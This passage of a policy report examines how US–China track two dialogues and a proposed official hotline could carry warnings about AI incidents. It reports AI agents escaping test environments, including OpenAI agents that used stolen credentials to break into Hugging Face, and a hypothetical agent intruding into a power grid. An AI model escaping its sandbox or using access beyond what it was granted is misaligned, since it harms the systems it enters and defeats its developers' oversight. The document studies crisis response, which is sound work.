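Personal ties did not help much in 2001. Prueher had visited China as head of the US Pacific Command in 1997 and told a Chinese naval officer that he remembered "wishing I had your telephone number" during the Taiwan crisis. Four years later he was ambassador in Beijing, and neither the Foreign Ministry nor the PLA would answer or return his calls. Kan concluded that "personal ties were not useful in crises". In Washington, Johnson invited He Yafei, a Chinese diplomat he knew well and respected, to talk without note-takers. He Yafei became flustered, repeated the demand for an apology and brought up the Belgrade bombing and the Opium Wars. Johnson was still able to explain that every further day of delay would do more harm. The two sides settled within days, but there is no evidence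 that the conversation was the reason.

Timing might help an unofficial messenger more than friendship would. In 1999 the Chinese leaders took until the afternoon of the second day to cut contacts. The scientist may have about as long, or longer if nobody in China has noticed the intrusion. Once the leaders have settled on a position, the professor would need their permission to discuss it with her.

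Much would also depend on whether the danger was still growing. If a model were spreading through Chinese networks and the scientist knew how to stop it, Beijing would have a strong practical reason to listen, as it did in 2020 when it feared an attack. If the company had already switched the agent off, her call would offer only an explanation, as Austin's did in 2023, and Chinese leaders might see more advantage in keeping Washington waiting. The dialogues' record since 2019 is not enough to establish how their members would behave in either case, because AI did not cause any of the political breaks in that period.

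## What participants can say without disclosing secrets

Suppose the Chinese professor takes the call. The scientist in California must decide how much to tell him about her company's agent, and he must decide how much to tell her about the power network it entered. Each knows things that a company or a government would want kept from the other.

### How a dialogue can give too much away

Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted possible topics for track two dialogues by the risk that discussing them would spread dangerous know-how or unintentionally reveal capabilities. They were considering scheduled meetings, not emergencies.

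Participants can contribute to proliferation even if they discuss only safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model easier to steer and so safer, but also more useful to an army or a hacker. Similarly, research into what happens inside models seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

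A participant might reveal capabilities deliberately, to build trust, or by accident. If an American mentions that his company has started testing whether its models can help someone build biological weapons, a Chinese listener may conclude that the models have become good at biology. A sudden tightening of safeguards or a speaker's repeated references to cyberattacks can also suggest new capabilities. The listener may be wrong but could still report the conclusion home as fact.

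A rival that knows about a country's strength can plan around it, and a rival that knows about a weakness, such as unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, can attack it. Guest and Williams are less sure that disclosure would speed up a race to build stronger systems, because formal models of such races give conflicting results.

| Theme | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from outside audits and from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose | Audit details that expose a model's architecture or training data |
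| National rules | Whether one regulator or several should handle AI | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Unpublished experiments that support a red line |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms about what researchers publish | How a company protects its model weights, the numbers that encode a model's abilities |
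| Accidents and misuse | Published research on deceptive models | Faults seen in an unreleased model |
| Safety techniques | Detecting abnormal behaviour; keeping AI systems safe when they interact | Better ways of using human feedback in training |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Whether a model can evade oversight, for instance by copying itself to an outside server | Whether a model can help build a biological weapon |

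The distinction in the last row comes from how these tests work. Evaluators often use special prompts or extra training to draw out a dangerous ability, so a good test for weapons knowledge partly shows how to get that knowledge from a model. Tests for whether a model evades its own operators are safer to share because a rival has less use for such a model. Even so, some tests make sense only for a model that has reached a certain level, and sharing one implies that the sharer has such a model.

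Almost everything in the safer column is general or already public. Guest and Williams concede that several of these discussions would be more productive with unpublished information, and they leave open how to weigh that benefit against the risk. A group that meets twice a year can manage without such information, but in an emergency people usually call to discuss it.

### What a warning can leave out

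A full warning about the power grid would name the model, explain the flaw that let it escape its test environment, and list the machines it entered. The company keeps the model's name and the flaw secret, and China would keep the list of machines secret.

The scientist could say much less and still be useful. She could tell the professor that an automated agent entered a particular operator's network through a remote maintenance account between two and nine on Saturday morning, Beijing time. She could say that the operator should close all such accounts, change the passwords and block two internet addresses, which she would read out. She could add that her company has stopped the agent but doesn't know whether it left software behind, and give him the number of an engineer who is waiting for a call.

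This message leaves out the model's name, its test scores and the mistake that connected it to the internet, because the operator can secure the network without them. It reveals that an American agent can break into a power company, but almost no one in Beijing would be surprised by that after the incidents of 2026.

It also gives the professor, and everyone he passes it to, a way into a Chinese power network. She might therefore give him only the operator's name and the telephone number, and save the account and the addresses for the operator's engineers. But she would then be withholding her best evidence of good faith from him.

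Some emergencies would require more disclosure. If a model were spreading through an unpatched vulnerability, defenders would need to know what the vulnerability was. They would also want to know what the model's files look like and how it hides, which would require the company to describe the model itself.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

American companies and agencies had to write a warning of this sort after AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the AI laboratories had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected. The administration asked them to pause the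 work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three American agencies publicly warned on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected or what the companies had found.

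In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) added that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards. The two companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, presumably because a timeline would help a rival estimate how fast their models were improving. They also said they would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned, which gave outsiders some reason to take the warning seriously without seeing the mathematics.

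A warning can omit the model, the flaw and the affected algorithms and still tell people what to do. This one was probably less helpful in China, where many systems use SM2, a national encryption standard. A Chinese engineer may still be guessing whether the weaknesses affect SM2. An American scientist who knew the answer could not have told a Chinese colleague without revealing part of what the companies were protecting.

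The secrecy also caused confusion. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes unfounded rumours, many of which he traces to a misreading of a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. There was time to correct these rumours, and the remedy already existed, but a government warned about an escaped model might have neither the time nor a remedy.

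The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that responsible disclosure of discoveries is essential, particularly when defenders need time to assess and fix a weakness. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her point about borders is hard to dispute.

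If she is right, secrecy only delays the discovery of such a flaw by others, and a Chinese laboratory may already have found what an American participant is withholding. That is a reason to warn Chinese defenders early. An intelligence official would reply that China's defenders and its hackers may work for the same government, so a warning to the defenders could reach the hackers.

### American rules and the OpenAI dismissals

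American classification rules apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's discovery doesn't become an official secret just because it is dangerous. This may be why the administration asked the laboratories to pause instead of ordering them to. Former officials, however, remain bound for life by the secrecy agreements they signed in office. Someone like Colin Kahl could relay a company's account of an accident, but he could not add what he had learned at the Pentagon about American cyber operations.

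Under the Export Administration Regulations, telling a foreign national about controlled technology counts as an export, even inside the United States, and may require a licence. Published information is exempt.

The controls on hacking tools also contain an exception useful in an emergency. Their limits on sharing technical knowledge do not apply to discussions of a vulnerability or an incident with the people responsible for fixing it. The power operator's engineers would clearly qualify, but the professor probably would not unless somebody had given him a role in the response. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the scientist to call the operator rather than the professor.

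Her employment contract is probably the tightest limit on what she can say. If her company approves the call, she can say whatever it has approved, subject to the other rules. If she calls without permission, she risks her job and perhaps prosecution, since taking trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is a serious federal crime. American law protects employees who confidentially disclose a trade secret to US officials or a lawyer to report a suspected offence, but it gives no similar protection for disclosing one to a scientist in Beijing.

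A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky it can be to communicate with outsiders, even American ones invited by the company. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

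*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

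Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right without knowing what the researchers shared. If OpenAI is right, a well-meaning employee can misjudge what counts as sensitive. If the researchers are right, removing the sensitive details may not protect someone who shares the rest. In either case, a company scientist who reads the story would be wise to get written permission before calling anyone in Beijing.

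These rules place the tightest limits on the people who know the most. An academic at IDAIS can speak freely but may have little to disclose, while the engineer with the logs needs her employer's approval to talk.

### Chinese rules and the October draft

The professor's limits are less clearly defined. China's state-secrets law covers science and technology, and a 2024 revision extended protection to "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. A person may not know beforehand that something is secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over an oil-industry database that the authorities had classified only after it was sold.

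Rules on software vulnerabilities are more precise and could be a bigger obstacle in an emergency. Since 2021 China has forbidden people to share details of unpublished vulnerabilities with foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the affected product. Suppose the agent got into the power network through an unpublished flaw in an American router. A Chinese engineer who found the flaw could tell the router's manufacturer, but not the AI company whose agent had used it.

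Sending logs from the power network to the American company would be even harder. China's data rules require a security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad, and the regulator normally has 45 working days to complete one. Chinese law also forbids giving data stored in the country to foreign police or courts without approval, so the FBI could not get the logs just by asking the operator.

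On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add further restrictions. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 14 technologies to the list of banned exports and 26 to the restricted list. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs.

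The ban on exporting agent technology would most affect a warning from China. If an agent that helped run a Chinese power grid began attacking foreign networks, its designers could perhaps tell an American what it was doing, but officials might treat an explanation of how it worked as an export of its core technology.

The draft would leave some room for technical contact. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through programming interfaces, which let outside users send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. An American engineer could therefore try to reproduce a fault in a publicly available Chinese model without the developer handing over anything restricted. But EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates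 Service Access* (2026) reports that advance registration already applies to some transfers. In an emergency, someone would have to decide quickly whether technical help was one of those transfers.

### Limits agreed in advance

One way to handle these restrictions is to settle beforehand what participants may share. Singer suggests that the two countries compare ways of organising red teams, but not reveal the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive data. He would also keep specialist knowledge in fields such as biology out of the exchange. He wants the US government to work closely with the companies that build the models to avoid accidentally giving away intellectual property or national security information.

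Singer was writing about official talks, but the same approach could make unofficial ones more candid. A participant who declines to discuss a prompt looks evasive unless everyone has already agreed to exclude prompts, in which case the refusal reveals very little. Agreed limits would also let company lawyers approve a category of information once, before a crisis, instead of reviewing each sentence during one.

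But an agreement about testing methods would not cover most of what the scientist needs to say. Her company would also have to approve a short list of facts she could share in an emergency, such as the time of an intrusion, the network affected, the steps needed to stop it and a telephone number. Using the same list for minor incidents would help, because if the company normally reported how an agent got in and then suddenly refused, the refusal would suggest that the agent had found something new.

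Companies should not draw up the list alone. Singer warns that they have their own interests. One is avoiding embarrassment, which can look like protecting secrets. For example, admitting the configuration error that let the agent onto the internet would embarrass the company, but explaining it would do little to help a rival build a better model.

The participants in a dialogue could draft such a list, since they know what engineers need and what makes officials nervous, but they could not put it into effect themselves. An American company can authorise its own employees, but no understanding reached at a track two meeting would protect the professor if a Chinese prosecutor later decided he had revealed a secret.

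## How unofficial contacts could support an official incident channel

A list of facts that a company is allowed to share in an emergency is more useful if a government official is ready to receive them. If the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 opens, with officials on duty at both ends, the scientist in California will have less reason to call the professor, because the US government can warn the Chinese government directly. People like her could still help, but mostly by preparing for an incident beforehand.

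### Designs for the line

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid misreading each other. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI work.

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the most often cited precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Washington and Moscow agreed to create them in 1987 and still keep them open around the clock. Their staff mostly exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile launches, in formats the two governments agreed on in advance. The format makes a notice easy to translate, and because the link is dedicated, the receiver knows which government sent it.

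Elmgren and Koh adapt this model to AI in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The State Department already hosts the American nuclear centre, so they suggest it lead on the American side, with a deputy director from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which assesses models before deployment and is close to senior leaders. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels may disrupt military contacts more easily.

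The post defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count. Alerts would be voluntary and contain only technical facts, using a template that could borrow from existing AI incident databases. The post mentions three tiers governing the channel's use but does not describe them or discuss how to authenticate a message.

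The channel would also exclude attribution, the question of who was responsible. That would keep many arguments out of the channel, but an assurance that nobody ordered an intrusion is also a claim about responsibility. Washington could use the channel to report what an AI agent had done, but might have to send the assurance another way.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, proposes a US–China military hotline. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a government could use the hotline to explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last explanation may be the most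 useful, because a government can honestly give it early in a crisis, before it knows what happened.

Ruhl would accept either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. His model is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. His version could also require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Both sides would then use the line often, but would have to reveal plans that companies and armed forces normally guard closely.

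Others have argued for a hotline more generally. Lucy Luo examined whether one was feasible before she joined the Carnegie Endowment, according to Carnegie's profile *Lucy Luo*, and has since argued for one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline*. In October 2026, two weeks after the summit, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure line for major malfunctions, loss of control and other incidents that threatened either country's security. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that her plan would also require independent safety audits of the most dangerous models in the United States. She wants companies to report serious failures too, which matters because the government has to receive an alert before it can pass it on.

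| Proposal | Who would answer | What would prompt a message | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Foreign ministries, with technical agencies behind them | A sudden AI incident that needs an urgent, large-scale response | A voluntary exchange of technical facts |
| Jiang, in AsiaOne | The two militaries | An AI operation that could look like an attack | Time to investigate before either side retaliates |
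| Ruhl | Staff of a new line or of existing hotlines | An accident, a major training run or a new military system | Leaders manage the incident, if there is one |
| Godek and Elmgren | Technical subgroups under a coordinating group | Whatever the two sides agree in their notification procedures | Consultation and a joint review |

### The maritime precedent

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Its members would agree how to notify each other of incidents, develop shared definitions, routinely exchange information about risks and domestic rules, and review each incident afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead it, and its subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Physical incidents with military AI, such as an AI-guided drone hitting the wrong target, would go to existing defence channels.

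The plan's structure comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministries signed in January 1998. Under it, American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Beijing suspended these talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and has some value for both.

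The maritime agreement is a better model for reviewing incidents than for reporting them. It was three years old when the EP-3 collision happened, yet the ambassador's calls went unanswered. The officers met again in Shanghai in April 2025, but The Watch, an American military magazine, quotes Politico's judgement that recent military talks, including that meeting, "didn't provide a reliable crisis communications link".

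In a maritime incident, the navy can order its captains to keep their distance, and the officers who meet afterward speak for the people who caused the problem. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 began inside companies, so officials reviewing one would need engineers to explain it. Including industry in the subgroups is one of the plan's strengths, though a company may be reluctant to discuss its failures in front of Chinese officials and possibly its competitors.

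In *Before the first AI crisis*, published as the September summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. All three write for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that also works on CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system meant to help prevent or contain conflict. Elmgren and Koh similarly want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep their channel "operationally warm".

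Routine use helps staff learn the format, notice when a telephone number has changed, and get used to one another's English or Chinese. It doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer in a crisis. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Honolulu, described the US and Chinese militaries as using the Defense Telephone Link regularly, but in February 2023 Beijing refused US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's call about the Chinese balloon.

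Regular contact can keep staff ready to respond to an alert, but their leaders still have to let them answer. One modest remedy would be a rule that the duty officer may always confirm receipt without seeking approval. The sender would then know that the message had arrived, and the confirmation would not commit the government to anything.

A new incident channel could cause confusion by overlapping with existing hotlines. Besides the presidential hotline and the defence link, the two governments set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016, according to War on the Rocks. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the report would arguably belong on both the cybercrime hotline and the new channel.

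### Definitions and severity levels

Unofficial groups have made more progress on agreeing definitions than on the other tasks they could take on. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published their glossaries, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* mentions a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the dangers from non-state actors. Tsinghua CISS has suggested that the official dialogue sort risks into malfunctions, systemic risks and misuse by non-state actors, as the International AI Safety Report does. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for quite different degrees of autonomy.

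Severity has received less attention. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, argues that the two governments still have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, which makes it easier to mistake a technical event for an attack. In Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance*, Melanie Sisson describes ways of ranking military AI crises, such as by likelihood or harm to civilians. States could use such a ranking to decide which dangers to govern first, but a duty officer needs something simpler.

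The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which states report disease outbreaks, are a possible model. A state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

A version for AI might ask the following:

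- Has the system caused serious harm, or could it do so soon?
- Did it behave in a way its developer did not expect?
- Has it affected the other country, or might it?
- Could the other government mistake the event for an attack?

The last three answers would have been yes for a Chinese version of the Medicare breach, and Washington would have sent an alert. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, Washington probably would not have sent one, because the breach needed no large-scale response.

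The looser test would produce many more alerts, and staff might learn to ignore them. An unofficial group could apply both tests to the public cases from 2026 and count the alerts each would have produced. This would require no secret information and would give the governments some idea of the workload before they agreed to anything. No dialogue has published such a count.

### Exercises, contact lists and interpreters

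Participants in the dialogues have rehearsed AI crises for years, but usually with everyone in the same room. To test a channel, the organisers would have to put the two teams in separate buildings, let them communicate only through a mock version of it, and start on a weekend. They should also make some of the people the players need unreachable. There is no public record of a US–China exercise like this on AI.

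Lists of technical contacts are also still mostly proposals, as are the official contact points that the INHR and CNAS biology group asked for in 2025. Participants have surely swapped numbers privately, but numbers go out of date. If 3 per cent of the people on a list changed jobs or numbers each month, about 69 per cent of the entries would still work after a year, and fewer than half after two. Dialogues that meet twice a year are well placed to correct such a list, and could test it with one unannounced call to each person.

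The people who explain an alert to officials will need different preparation. Asia Society names nine American bodies with a role in governing frontier AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, and says that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models. China has at least eight, including the military and two security ministries. An alert may therefore reach officials who have never read a model's logs. They will want to know what the system can still do, how sure the engineers are, and what they must decide in the next hour.

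Kimmel urges both governments to bring in experts from laboratories, universities and think tanks but keep the decisions for themselves. He suggests that Washington begin by asking for public comments on the AI talks, as it did for the new Board of Trade. Washington would also have to choose a few outsiders in advance for emergencies, give the American ones security clearances and pay for their training. No government or dialogue organiser has announced such a programme for the channel.

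Outsiders who accepted such a role would become part of the official system. They could no longer speak as freely at a track two meeting, and their Chinese counterparts would be right to treat them differently.

Many of the line's designers already know the dialogues well. Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote two of the designs above, joined Kelly and Beall on their trip to China in spring 2026, and Luo works with Singer in the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*. Brookings scheduled a public discussion on 23 November of the official dialogue and the incident channel, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). So the designers can easily test their ideas with Chinese experts, though both groups may overlook problems that only an officer staffing the line at night would notice.

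### One alert from detection to reply

Suppose the power-grid intrusion happens after the line has opened in roughly the form Elmgren and Koh suggest. The engineer notices it at 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, which is 9 p.m. on Friday in Washington in winter. The times below are invented and, judging by the real incidents of 2026, optimistic.

| Beijing time | What officials and the company do | What an unofficial contact would add |
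|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The company stops the agent and calls CAISI | Help, if the scientist already knows whom to call there |
| 11:00 | CAISI and the State Department write the first notice | Confusion, if she gives the professor her own account now |
| 11:30 | A Foreign Ministry duty officer confirms receipt and alerts the internet regulator | Duplication, if the professor reports the same facts |
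| 12:30 | The regulator tells the power company to close its remote maintenance accounts | Help, if the regulator asks the professor to explain the notice |
| 16:00 | Washington sends a second notice with corrections | Confusion, if the scientist's earlier account is still circulating |
| 20:00 | Beijing replies with its findings and questions | Help, if the scientist assists American officials with the answers |

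The first notice should be short, with a reference number, the time of the intrusion, the network affected, the steps needed to secure it, an engineer's telephone number and the hour of the next update. It should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects. The State Department cannot know by eleven whether any American agency was involved, so the notice should say that Washington is still checking.

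If Beijing does not confirm receipt by noon, American officials could ask the scientist to call the professor and tell him only that Washington sent notice number one at 11:30 and would like someone to look at it. He would learn nothing secret and would not have to vouch for her account. If his institute forbids him to pass on even that, the two governments are no worse off.

This arrangement would keep the authority of an official notice while using a personal tie to draw attention to it. It would work only if both governments had approved it beforehand. Otherwise the professor would take a risk by making the call, and the official who answers may wonder why the Americans are using a private messenger. It also wouldn't help if Beijing were deliberately refusing to respond, because Beijing would already know about the notice.

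### Contradictory messages

The Cuban missile crisis, which led to the first hotline, also shows how a second messenger can mislead. On 26 October 1962 Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington, had lunch with John Scali, a reporter for ABC News. Scali told the State Department that Moscow might withdraw its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy's advisers took this for an offer from the Kremlin and used it to interpret a letter from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. When another letter arrived the next day with tougher terms, the Soviet position seemed to have changed. Feklisov had apparently acted without authority, and each man later said that the other had suggested the deal.

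In the power-grid case, the scientist might tell the professor at eleven that the agent entered one network. If investigators have found a second by four, the earlier account will conflict with the official notice even though nobody lied.

An official who sees the discrepancy may reasonably become more suspicious. In the earlier example, a reassuring message raised the leader's estimate of the chance of an accident from 20 to 43 per cent, or odds of 3 to 4. If contradictory accounts are twice as common after attacks as after accidents, noticing a contradiction halves those odds to 3 to 8, or 27 per cent, which reverses most of the increase.

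The safest rule would be for unofficial contacts to stop passing on information about an incident once an official notice exists. If a participant must mention the incident, she should give the number of the latest notice and add nothing. Any question from the Chinese side should go through the official channel, where the company and the government can give one answer. Dialogue organisers could agree this rule now and practise it in an exercise.

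But a rule of silence would also remove a check on the official account. If a government were playing down an incident, a scientist who contradicted it might be telling the truth. Participants would have to decide for themselves whether to break the rule and take the legal risk. For most incidents, consistency probably matters more than this check, because early reports are more likely to be mistaken than dishonest.

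### Rehearsals and the real event

Exercises could give people false confidence by preparing them for the wrong kind of incident. The agents that actually broke into systems came from commercial tests, and their developers often learned of the break-ins much later. An organiser writing a scenario about an AI cyberattack before 2026 might instead have imagined a military agent and a government that knew about the intrusion from the start.

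An exercise is therefore more useful for testing procedures than for predicting incidents. Players can find out whether the night officer has the right telephone number, or whether both teams understand "contained" in the same way, even if the next incident looks nothing like the scenario. Organisers can also give them a first report that turns out to be wrong. Players may still hold back, because showing how slowly a ministry responds would reveal a weakness to the other side.

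### Money and attention after the line opens

A working official channel could make unofficial contacts look unnecessary. Private donors often look for problems that governments neglect, and officials with a direct line may stop reading reports from track two dialogues. In Beijing, a ministry that runs the channel might prefer that scholars leave the subject alone.

Even with both military hotlines in place, unofficial dialogues reportedly carried a warning in 2020 and later helped Washington work out how to restart the suspended military talks. A new incident channel could also be suspended, and someone would then have to explore how to reopen it.

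Keeping the unofficial ties would cost little. The Pentagon spent roughly $330,000 a year on the nuclear dialogue. A donor or government that wanted more than general discussion could fund specific work, such as an annual test of the contact list, a weekend exercise through a mock channel, or a comparison of alert thresholds using real incidents. The organisers could then publish enough of the results for outsiders to judge whether the next warning would get through faster.
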